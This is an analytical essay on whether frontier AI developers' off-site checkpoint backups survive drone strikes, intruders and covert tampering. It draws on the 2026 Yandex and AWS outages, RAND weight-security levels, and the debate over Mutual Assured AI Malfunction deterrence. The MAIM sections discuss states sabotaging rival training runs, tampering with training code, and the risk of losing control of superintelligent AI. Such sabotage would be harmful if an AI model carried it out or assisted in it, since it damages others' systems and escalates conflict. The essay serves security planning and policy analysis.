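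An accident can also destroy a site's only copy. In September 2025, a fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon reportedly destroyed a large file store that had no outside backup. This suggests that large organisations sometimes keep big stores of data without an off-site copy, though it isn't evidence about AI developers in particular.

### Several sites in one campaign

An attacker may also target a second site hundreds of kilometres away. On 2 March, AWS began investigating failures in the second UAE zone and in Bahrain within about three minutes of each other, although Bahrain is a separate region in another country. A customer who had copied data from the first UAE zone to Bahrain would have had damage at both sites within a day and might have lost both copies by September.

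In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in four days. They struck Sasovo on the 8th, Kaluga on the 9th and Vladimir on the 11th. The towns are roughly 200 to 400 km apart. Kaluga was the biggest of the three sites, and the strike disabled several of its modules. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* gives its design capacity as 63 megawatts (MW), but its grid connection allowed at most 49 MW, and Yandex hasn't disclosed how much equipment was installed there.

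Yandex seems to have planned for losing one site. A person familiar with its systems told the news outlet The Bell that the company could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could threaten its core services, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Moving a copy to a different Russian company might not have helped either, since strikes hit about five data centres in Russia that month, belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Russia had hit data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

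A developer will badly underestimate the risk of losing both the training site and the off-site copy if it treats the two losses as independent, because one war could destroy both. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of war each year, and each site has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed in that war. The yearly chance of losing the training site is then 0.5 per cent, and the chance of losing both sites is 0.25 per cent. Multiplying 0.5 per cent by itself gives 0.0025 per cent, which is 100 times too low. A third site exposed to the same war would only halve the risk again, whereas a copy somewhere the attacker can't or won't strike would nearly eliminate it. The developer should therefore consider who might attack the second site as well as how far away it is. AWS, for example, advised its UAE customers to recover in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

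Linked failures also occur on a small scale. Yandex's cloud disks store data on several servers so that the data survives if two servers in a group fail. In June 2020, three servers in one group failed within 90 minutes, before the system had finished making new copies, and some customers lost data. Databases that ran across several zones lost no data, according to Yandex Cloud's *Проблемы при работе с дисками 19 июня 2020 года* (2020).

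Successive strikes leave some time to react. In the 17 hours between the first and second failures in the UAE, a 10 Gb/s line could have carried a 14 TB checkpoint to another continent five times over. A developer who loses either the training site or the site with the copy should immediately make another copy somewhere else. However, the developer would have to compete for capacity with others doing the same. AWS warned of longer waits for new machines in the undamaged zones because of increased demand.

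The attacker might also cut the line that carries the off-site copies before striking the data centre. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Once the line is down, training and on-site saves continue but no new copies leave the site, so the longer the line stays down, the more training a strike could destroy. A second cable on a different route reduces this risk. The developer also needs an alarm that sounds when the newest complete off-site copy is older than it should be, since the training cluster would appear to be working normally.

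### What Yandex's recovery figures can and can't show

On 10 November, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. It blamed the loss of the other 2.84 per cent on critical equipment damage and on customers who had no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data, according to the company statement in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» раскрыл, сколько клиентских данных потеряно из-за атак на дата-центры* (2026).

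This supports the case for separate backups, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Yandex doesn't make clear whether the 97.16 per cent is a share of all its cloud data or only of the data at the damaged sites. If it covers all the data, much of it may never have been in danger. TechRadar adds that Yandex hasn't disclosed how many customers lost data or how the losses were divided between sites. Yandex also has an interest in blaming customers, and it doesn't say in its statement where the successful backups were.

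The month-long recovery suggests that a strike can stop a data centre without destroying all its drives, so a developer might be able to retrieve a checkpoint from the wreckage. But the developer couldn't count on this, and waiting a month for a checkpoint would take longer than repeating a few days of training on another cluster.

Yandex has since turned on backups by default for new virtual machines and opened a zone at a new location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Customers can still turn the backups off. Carnegie Endowment's *Data Retrievability and Backup Arrangements* (2022) had warned that cloud customers might not know about backup arrangements or be able to set them up. Frontier developers have more expertise than most cloud customers, but they too can forget to add a new cluster or storage system to the backup schedule.

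The strikes came closer to an AI training cluster than those in the Gulf. Yandex had two of its three supercomputers in Sasovo and the third in Vladimir, and used them to train its language model YandexGPT, among other things. Yandex says all three were undamaged and it has already moved them to new sites, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. In an earlier investigation, the outlet T-invariant concluded that soot had entered the servers through the outside-air cooling system and caused widespread short circuits, and it expected cleaning to take up to half a year, according to the summary in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). No independent inspection seems to have settled the matter.

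None of these accounts reports whether a training run was under way or what happened to its checkpoints. Any such run would not have been a frontier run. The machines use NVIDIA A100 chips, which came out in 2020, and ranked 101st, 134th and 161st among the world's supercomputers in June 2026, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia is up to three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Sberbank, which develops AI itself, puts the gap at six to nine months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

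### Intruders who delete or encrypt the copies

Storing a copy far away doesn't protect it from an intruder who can log in to both sites. The program that sends checkpoints to the distant site needs permission to write there, and developers often let it delete old copies too. Someone who takes over that program, or an administrator's account, can erase the off-site copies or encrypt them with a key that only the attacker has. If the program mirrors the training site's storage, the intruder doesn't need access to the second site, because the program will repeat every deletion there, perhaps within minutes.

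The best remedy is storage where nobody can delete or change a file before a set date. The distant site should also have its own administrator accounts, so that a password stolen from the training site doesn't work there. In a stricter arrangement, the distant site fetches the checkpoints itself, with read-only access to the training site, so the training site needs no access to the copies.

Locking files raises storage costs. A developer who sent a 14 TB checkpoint every 40 minutes and locked each one for 30 days would accumulate 1,080 of them, or about 15 PB. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost about $300,000 a month. Locking only one a day would reduce that to $8,400. If intruders then erased every unlocked copy just before a strike, the developer would lose up to about a day of training instead of the whole run.

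### Corruption that reaches every copy

Copying software can verify that a checkpoint arrived unchanged, but not that the training state it holds was good. A faulty chip may have computed wrong results without reporting an error, a problem Google expected when it trained Gemini Ultra. A saboteur may have altered the training code or data, one of the covert methods that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest states could use against rivals. Either way, each new checkpoint contains the damage, and the software copies it to the off-site location.

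Suppose an intruder changes the code on day 50 of a run on 100,000 GPUs so that the model learns slightly the wrong thing. The developer sends a copy off-site every 40 minutes, but its staff don't discover the change until day 60, so all 360 copies from those ten days contain the damage. The newest clean copy dates from just before the change, so the developer loses ten days of training, or 24 million GPU-hours, worth $72 million at $3 each. Copying every minute would have saved less than 40 minutes of training.

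The developer loses even more if it has deleted the clean copy. If the distant site holds only the two newest checkpoints, both are corrupt, and the developer has to start again from random weights. In general:

lost progress = time until discovery + time from the newest clean copy still kept to the start of the corruption

The table compares several ways of keeping 14 TB checkpoints at the distant site, as of day 60. The losses from a strike are averages, calculated for a 100 Gb/s line.

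| What the distant site keeps | Storage | Monthly cost at $20 per TB | Lost in a strike | Lost to corruption found after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two newest copies, sent every 40 minutes | 28 TB | $560 | 42 minutes | all 60 days |
| Every 40-minute copy from the last week | 3,528 TB | $71,000 | 42 minutes | all 60 days |
| The two newest, plus one from each week | 140 TB | $2,800 | 42 minutes | 10 to 17 days |
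| The two newest, plus one from each day | 868 TB | $17,000 | 42 minutes | 10 to 11 days |
| One copy a day, all kept | 840 TB | $17,000 | 12.4 hours | 10 to 11 days |

Frequent copies reduce the loss from a strike, but a run also needs old copies to limit the loss from corruption. The plan in the second row uses the most storage and still loses the whole run to corruption, because its oldest copy is seven days old. Keeping one copy from each week protects far better for a twenty-fifth of the cost. These old copies also need to be off-site, or a strike after the sabotage would destroy the only clean ones.

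A long history of copies also helps the developer find out when the damage began. If it has 60 daily copies and a test that can detect the damage, it can test the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, finding the day within six tests. Designing the test may be the hard part, since subtle sabotage might show up only in unusual situations.

The developer won't always have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. If a brief hardware fault shifted the weights only slightly, further training might correct them, and the developer could check by comparing a short continuation of the run with one from a clean copy. Deliberate tampering is harder to dismiss because the developer may not know everything the intruder changed. Staff can reduce the loss most by finding corruption sooner, for example by regularly repeating a few training steps on different chips to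 compare the results, and by requiring a second person to approve every code change. Repeating steps would catch a faulty chip but miss altered code that runs identically on every chip.

### A good copy the developer can't use

Developers usually encrypt checkpoints, and an encrypted copy is useless without its key. If the only system that holds the key is at the training site, losing that system in a strike makes the off-site copy unreadable. AWS's list of disrupted services in the UAE included its Key Management Service and Secrets Manager, which store customers' encryption keys and passwords. AWS didn't report that any customer had permanently lost a key, but the disruption shows that these services can fail along with the storage. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, so a second copy takes almost no space, but the developer needs to keep it somewhere that will survive the strike and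 that an intruder in the main system can't reach.

The same applies to the training code and its settings. The list also included AWS's sign-in service and the registry from which its customers load packaged software. A developer with intact weights but no code would still have what the model had learned, but would have to rebuild the program that trains it. Engineers probably have parts of the code on their own computers, though perhaps not the exact version that was running.

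The second site also needs the training data, which the developer can copy there in advance. Without the data, the weights are still usable, but the developer must collect and clean the data again before it can finish the run as planned. The copy should also preserve the order of the examples, because a checkpoint that records a position of 40 trillion tokens is of little use if nobody knows which tokens came before it.

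An off-site copy may fail to save the run if the developer has never tested restarting training from it. A checksum can show that the files at both sites match, but not that they are enough to restart training. The backup may lack a file that the training software always loaded from its own drives, a software update may have changed the checkpoint format, or the software may be unable to adapt the saved state to a replacement cluster of a different size. If the developer discovers the problem only after a strike, the machine that held the missing data or software may be gone.

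A realistic test starts at the second site with nothing from the first. Staff there fetch the key, code, data and checkpoint, load the model and run it on a fixed batch of examples. The loss should match the value the training cluster recorded for the same batch, apart from tiny rounding differences. They then train for a few dozen steps and check that the loss follows the original run's. These steps test the optimizer state, which the first comparison doesn't.

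A trillion-parameter model's training state and gradients take up about 16 TB of GPU memory, which would fill 200 H100s with 80 GB each, and intermediate results need additional room. A two-hour test restore of the off-site copy on 512 H100s would cost about $3,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, so a developer could afford to run one every week. The test would reveal missing keys and files, but not every problem that might arise when the run restarts on 100,000 chips.

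## Do developers keep off-site copies, and does guarding against theft discourage them?

Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance have described how they save checkpoints at the training site, but have not said in those descriptions whether they also keep copies elsewhere. Some distant copies probably exist, because developers may train on several sites at once or serve finished models from many data centres. Protecting models from theft makes such copies harder to keep. If a developer limits how much data can leave a cluster to prevent theft of the weights, its own checkpoints can't leave by that route either. A separate, guarded route mostly solves this, but storing a copy off-site gives thieves a second site to attack.

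### What developers have documented

Published papers on checkpointing mostly deal with quick recovery from server failures, which doesn't require distant backups. A developer that fears an attack also has good reason not to publish where its backups are. AWS's and Yandex's statements about data lost in the 2026 drone strikes concern cloud customers, so they don't show whether frontier developers keep off-site copies.

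Security research gives some indirect evidence that frontier AI companies move full model weights between sites. For its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at these companies. The report's recommendations allow separate copies of the weights for training, research and production, and mention setting up a new data centre as a reason to copy them in full. The report doesn't show that companies regularly copy unfinished runs or include the optimizer state.

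Stray copies may exist too. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though she expected companies to cut back on this. Weights on a laptop in another city could survive a strike, but RAND recommends against such copies at all but the lowest of its security levels. A developer that tightens its security therefore loses any accidental backups and needs to plan its off-site copies.

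### Copies that training and serving leave behind

When a developer trains a model across distant sites, each site can hold a full, current copy of the training state, depending on how the developer divides it. The table shows what another site might hold if a strike destroyed the main one.

| Arrangement | What the other site holds | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, full state at each site | Weights and optimizer state | Resume, losing about one step |
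| Data parallelism, optimizer state split between sites | Working weights and part of the optimizer state | Restart part of the optimizer |
| Different layers at each site | Some of the layers | Nothing, without the missing layers |
| Reinforcement-learning workers at the other site | Recent working weights | Restart the whole optimizer |
| Serving a finished version | Weights of that version | Repeat all training since that version |

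Training software can save memory by splitting the optimizer state and the full-precision weights evenly between two sites. Each site then holds all the 2-byte working weights but only half of the other 12 bytes per parameter, so if one site is destroyed, 8 of the 14 bytes survive. A developer that wants the second site to serve as a backup can keep the full state at both sites, which takes more memory, or write ordinary checkpoints to storage at both.

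Google's Gemini runs kept full copies of the model in several data centres, though these may have been close together. Microsoft has linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are far enough apart for one to survive a strike on the other, but the link doesn't show how Microsoft divides the training state between them.

Serving a finished model can spread its weights much more widely. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), third-party partners must apply equivalent security controls, including access approval for model deployments. A finished model may therefore survive on other companies' systems if a strike destroys the site where it was trained.

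These serving copies contain no optimizer state and no training progress made after the served version. Suppose a strike destroys the training site when a developer is 20 days into further training of a model it already serves. The developer loses only those 20 days, or 48 million GPU-hours on a 100,000-GPU cluster, plus the hours it needs to rebuild the optimizer state. If it was training a new model from random weights instead, the serving copies preserve none of the run. Developers may also serve weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which are a poorer starting point for further training.

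### Why security advice favours fewer copies

Every copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and RAND warns that one poorly guarded copy can undo otherwise thorough security. RAND sorts defences into five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers they could probably stop. SL3 covers criminal groups and disloyal employees, SL4 most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

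At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. These rules allow an off-site backup, but sending a checkpoint every 40 minutes would require 3,240 approvals over a 90-day run. The developer would presumably have to approve the backup site once and treat each new checkpoint as an update to an approved copy.

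At SL4, several protected sites may each hold a copy, but hardware limits how much data can leave each one. RAND suggests a yearly limit such as 5 per cent of the weights' size. At SL5, the weights used in training stay on a completely isolated network, and no more than 50 GB a month may leave it by any means.

The SL5 limit has an exception for sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but never release its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. If developers served their models from these devices, as RAND recommends, the serving copies might no longer work as backups, because nobody could load the weights from them into a new training cluster.

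In a newer draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out detailed requirements for RAND's top level that restrict links between sites even more tightly. Each weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer above the enclave's limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives. They acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. If so, that training would no longer leave copies behind.

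Probably few developers, if any, follow the strictest rules yet. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group she co-founded, produced the 2026 draft and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

By May 2025, Anthropic had set preliminary limits on how fast data could leave systems that hold model weights, though it did not publish the rate. It explained that because the weights are so large, these limits make a thief easier to detect and block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time and said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

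In a later report, RAND contrasted weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. A developer can gather its weights in one place and guard them, whereas insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. If a developer keeps all its weights on one site, a strike there can destroy them all at once, though staff who work elsewhere would keep their know-how.

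### Why a limit on theft also blocks checkpoints

Sending a 14 TB checkpoint every 40 minutes adds up to 504 TB a day. A thief needs much less, because the 16-bit weights of the same trillion-parameter model take up only 2 TB. 4-bit versions still perform fairly well, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief might copy just 4 bits of each weight, or 0.5 TB in total.

| Limit on outgoing data | 4-bit weights (0.5 TB) | 16-bit weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
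|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 16-bit weights a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 5 years | 20 years | 140 years |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 10 months | 3.3 years | 23 years |
| Enough for one checkpoint a week | 6 hours | 1 day | 1 week |
| Enough for one checkpoint every 40 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 40 minutes |

At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint is 28 times as large as the 4-bit weights. A limit on outbound data that makes a thief wait 30 days for the 4-bit weights therefore makes the developer wait 840 days to send one checkpoint. If the developer raises the limit enough to send a checkpoint every day, a thief could take the 4-bit weights in 51 minutes. Sending only the 16-bit weights each day would lengthen that to only six hours.

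Frequent copying also makes a theft harder to notice. The 4-bit weights are only 0.1 per cent of the 504 TB the developer sends each day, so an alarm based on total volume would probably miss them. The developer would have to check where the data goes as well as how much leaves.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be a very useful defence and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. A strict limit would prevent routine off-site copying, which is a legitimate use, unless the copies could leave by another route.

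### How a developer could send copies safely

Encrypting each checkpoint before it leaves the site protects it from anyone who taps the line or steals a drive. But encryption doesn't make the checkpoint smaller, so it doesn't help with the limit on outgoing data. It also hides the contents from the equipment that monitors that data, which can then distinguish a backup from stolen weights only by destination. A thief could also keep an encrypted copy and try to steal the key later.

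If the developer sends backups over a dedicated link to one guarded site, it can keep a strict limit on every other connection. Adding a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, prevents an intruder at the backup site from using the link to reach the training cluster. However, the diode also blocks requests to resend damaged files, so the training site has to send extra data for repairing errors or send every file twice. Sending every file twice would raise the required speed from 47 to 93 Gb/s.

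The 2026 draft would forbid even this link if it connected two weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. For links between less sensitive parts of the isolated network, they require at least two such devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

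The backup site needs strong protection too, though it should be easier to guard than the training site. Nobody has to run experiments or serve customers there, so it needs few staff and little software.

The developer also has to decide who holds the encryption key. A strike could destroy a key that exists in only one place, but every extra copy is another one to steal. Secret sharing can split the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it, while any two parts reveal nothing about it. If each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable after an attack, and a 10 per cent chance of letting a thief get their part, the developer has about a 0.9 per cent chance of losing the key and the same chance of having it stolen.

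| Who holds the key | Developer can't use it | Thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Two people, each with the whole key | 1% | 19% |
| Five people, any three of whom can rebuild it | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others. If all five worked at the training site, one strike could make the backup useless. At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key, so the developer would need to split the key from the start.

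Under the 2026 draft, developers would have to move full checkpoints off-site on drives. Writing 14 TB to a single drive at 250 megabytes per second would take almost 16 hours, but splitting the data across 14 drives and writing to them all at once would take a little over an hour.

If a courier leaves once a day, and loading, travel and checking take 12 hours, a strike would destroy 24 hours of training on average and 36 at worst. On 100,000 GPUs, the average loss is 2.4 million GPU-hours, worth $7.2 million at $3 each. Copying every 40 minutes over a 100 Gb/s line would reduce the average to 42 minutes, but even the daily courier prevents about 98 per cent of the loss that a developer with no off-site copy would suffer.

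Daily deliveries may be practical, since Thiergart and colleagues speculate that distant sites could train together by exchanging gradients on physical media once a day. But thieves can rob or bribe a courier, and a war may close the roads when the backup is needed most. Weekly deliveries would give thieves fewer opportunities, but the average loss would rise to four days.

At SL3, a dedicated encrypted link seems better, because it keeps the backup recent without daily deliveries. A developer that follows the 2026 draft would probably have to use drives.

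### Is theft or the loss of a site the greater danger?

RAND's report covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It says that keeping models available is also important but outside its scope. Its advice to keep few copies therefore doesn't mean that RAND judged theft more dangerous than the loss of a site.

Developers have good reasons to prioritise preventing theft over preparing for a strike. A state can steal weights secretly and deny it, whereas bombing another country's data centre could start a war. RAND describes SL4 attackers as able to carry out such cyber operations more than 100 times a year, and says that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. A developer with enough machines can repeat lost training, but it can't take back stolen weights. Thiergart adds that thieves can remove a model's safety training.

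The drone strikes of 2026 strengthened the argument for giving the loss of a site as much weight as theft. In 2025, Thiergart argued that rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other once AI systems did much of AI research. A rival that had caught up would have less to gain from stealing weights, but might still want to stop the other side from pulling ahead. She said nobody knew whether a developer would need days, weeks or months to recover from sabotage, and that it might never catch up.

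Her argument also covers covert tampering, and a recent off-site copy is little help against that. But her argument does support protecting a run's availability as well as its secrecy, and the 2026 draft lists both among its aims. However, the draft's strict rules on moving weights make off-site backups slower and harder to arrange.

A developer can compare the two dangers by estimating how much an extra copy would increase the risk of theft. Let s be the chance that a strike destroys the training site during a run, q the extra chance of theft because of the off-site copy, and C the cost of a theft. With a daily courier, the average value of the progress lost in a strike falls from $324 million to about $7 million. Ignoring the cost of the backup itself, the copy is worth keeping if:

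q·C < s·$317 million

If a strike has a 1 per cent chance and a theft would cost $10 billion, the copy is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of theft by less than about 0.03 percentage points. If a theft would cost $1 billion, the threshold is about 0.3 points. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but the example shows that a poorly guarded backup could do more harm than good.

The formula counts lost progress at the price of GPU time. A developer in a close race might value 45 days of training at several times that amount, and so accept a greater risk of theft. An extra copy adds less to that risk if many data centres already hold similar weights to serve customers. It could add much more for a secret model kept on a single site, although a rival might also be especially keen to destroy that run.

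## Does a surviving checkpoint weaken the threat of a strike?

An off-site checkpoint greatly weakens the threat of a strike on one cluster if the developer can move the run to another. If the developer can't, the run has to wait for new chips and power, perhaps for months, and the checkpoint shortens the total delay only a little. Backups alone therefore don't refute the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, but they do affect which attacks are worth making and when.

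### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it got that far, and that a state expecting this would hesitate to start one.

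The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. A state would act when a rival's project seemed about to threaten it. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help.

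*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an escalation ladder of threatened attacks that runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder attacks gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to go further.

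Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons why today's leading projects are vulnerable. Data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The essay doesn't discuss checkpoints or backups, but a backup wouldn't protect the data centres or the chip supply.

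MIRI argues that an attacker who tampers with a pre-training run would at best destroy some progress. Developers track the model's performance closely, so they would probably notice the tampering and could go back to the last good state. Unlike a physical strike, tampering leaves the cluster standing.

### Lost progress and the wait for new machines

If the replacement cluster is as fast as the old one, then:

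total delay = lost progress + time to regain equivalent capacity

In the earlier example, a strike hits at the end of day 60 of a 90-day run. If the developer has no other cluster and needs nine months (270 days) to get an equal one working, the run finishes 60 + 270 = 330 days late without an off-site copy, and 270 days and one hour late with a copy that is an hour old. The copy reduces the lost progress from 60 days to an hour, but the total delay by only 18 per cent.

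The nine months are an assumption, but long waits are plausible. Some of the Amazon sites that drones hit in March 2026 were still offline six months later. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that how quickly a new data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do, and that some projects are stuck in queues for permits and grid connections. It estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A government that considered the run urgent could shorten the wait by speeding up permits or taking chips from other users.

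A copy removes more than half of the delay only if repeating the lost training would take longer than replacing the cluster. Training runs rarely last more than about nine months. If replacing the cluster takes longer than that, even a perfect copy can't halve the delay.

The replacement may also be slower or faster than the original. Let W be the wait before training can resume, P the lost progress, R the training that remained when the strike came, and f the speed of the replacement relative to the old cluster. Then:

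delay = W + (P + R)/f − R

The table applies this to a strike at the end of day 60, when 30 days of training remained.

| Replacement cluster | Delay with no off-site copy | Delay with a copy one hour old |
|---|---|---|
| Equally fast, free within two days | 62 days | 2 days |
| Half as fast, free within two days | 152 days | 32 days |
| Equally fast, ready after nine months | 330 days | 270 days |
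| Twice as fast, ready after nine months | 285 days | 255 days |

A developer with another large cluster gains most from the copy. That cluster would probably be serving customers or running experiments, so moving the run there would interrupt that work, which the table doesn't account for. A developer with no other cluster benefits more from replacing the lost one quickly than from having the copy.

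In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that after a strike, developers could move training to other facilities and rebuild the ones they lost. They contrast this with nuclear retaliation, which would almost certainly devastate its target. Moving a half-finished run requires both a surviving checkpoint and enough available chips, so their argument is much stronger for a company with several large clusters than for one with nearly everything on a single campus.

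Wildeford and Delaney also expect training to depend less on particular sites as developers learn to distribute it. Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the counterargument that AI computing is currently very centralised and relatively easy to destroy. Plans for new sites suggest it will become more concentrated. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* mentions an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 11 gigawatts would power around seven million of them. A developer that lost a campus that size might have no other site able to take over its work, however many copies of the checkpoint it had.

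### Strikes near the end of a run

A surviving copy is more useful late in a run, because even a small cluster can finish the little training that remains. Suppose the developer has a second cluster that is a tenth as fast as the destroyed one and can take over within two days. The developer trains on the second cluster until the run is finished or an equal replacement for the main cluster arrives after nine months.

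| Strike at the end of | Delay with no off-site copy | Delay with a copy one hour old |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 273 days | 243 days |
| Day 60 | 303 days | 243 days |
| Day 80 | 323 days | 92 days |
| Day 89 | 332 days | 11 days |

A later strike does more damage if no copy survives, because it destroys more progress. If a copy does survive, the delay is about eight months for strikes up to roughly day 63 and then falls steeply. After a strike on day 89, the small cluster needs only ten or eleven days to finish the last day of training. Memory would be no obstacle, since a few hundred GPUs can hold the training state of a trillion-parameter model. The developer might also decide the model was already good enough and use the surviving weights without further training.

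Once the developer has installed a finished model in many data centres, destroying the training cluster would no longer destroy its weights. The 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model fit in the memory of four servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each, so the developer could keep using the model on the surviving machines.

The danger that Hendrycks and Khoja stress most comes from a huge fleet of AI systems doing research, which would need a great many chips. If strikes destroyed nine-tenths of those chips, the fleet would shrink by about as much, even if every weight survived. Threats against computing capacity therefore keep some of their force after training ends. But the attacker would have to hit many more sites, because the fleet could run in any data centre with suitable chips.

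### How long could strikes delay a whole country?

The table above covers a single training run. A quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese AI computing instead estimates how long attacks would delay superintelligence. It forecasts each country's computing capacity and algorithmic progress, subtracts the capacity a strike would destroy, and calculates how much later the country would reach a given level of AI.

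In the model, destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's current capacity causes little delay. More capacity is added each year than the last, so new data centres soon outweigh the loss. Attacks on the few plants that make and package advanced chips cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but they lose their effect once the developer has installed most of the chips it needs. Combining both kinds of attack keeps them effective for longer. The longest delays come from destroying 90 per cent of existing capacity, attacking the chip plants, and then destroying 90 per cent of new capacity every month.

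None of these attacks causes a delay of more than three years if it happens in the year before superintelligence. The estimate assumes that the country keeps racing and pays whatever rebuilding costs. Private investors might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could bomb again, which would lengthen the delay. The forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own development are also highly uncertain.

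The model treats a strike only as a loss of computing capacity, and its published outline has no term for lost training state. This omission matters little if developers keep recent off-site copies. If they don't, they may also have to repeat as much as nine months of training. That would add modestly to a three-year delay, but it could be much longer than the delay from destroying data centres alone.

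Copies also help a government concentrate its surviving chips on one project. In the model, giving nine-tenths of the remaining capacity to the leading company nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip plants. But if that company's newest AI model existed only at a destroyed site, the company would have to use the extra chips to train from an older model or from random weights.

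### Does the threat have to stop the project?

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. MIRI argues that denial is weak if sabotage only delays the project, because a state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that a rival will, may accept a delay. An effective threat would then have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that carries a much greater risk of war.

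As evidence, MIRI cites tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but Abecassis had not seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the players and organisers assumed about how quickly a damaged project could recover, which is the point in dispute.

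Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Mild sabotage would show a rival how alarmed other states were and encourage it to choose less risky methods. Protecting the project would cost the rival money it could otherwise spend on research. If the rival hardened its facilities anyway and refused to negotiate, other states would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could justify stronger action.

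This reply is more convincing for machines than for checkpoints. Even at cloud prices, sending a copy off-site every 40 minutes adds only about 0.3 per cent to the cost of GPU time, while the servers for a spare 100,000-GPU cluster would cost more than $4 billion. Off-site copies are also weak evidence of a developer's intentions, because any prudent company would want them in case of fire. An underground data centre or a large idle cluster would be better evidence that the developer was preparing to withstand an attack.

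Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue. Off-site copies appear to strengthen this objection, since a developer that continues and is attacked keeps most of its progress. But the objection is weaker against bombing than against tampering, because bombing destroys billions of dollars' worth of machines and may kill staff, both of which a developer keeps if it stops voluntarily.

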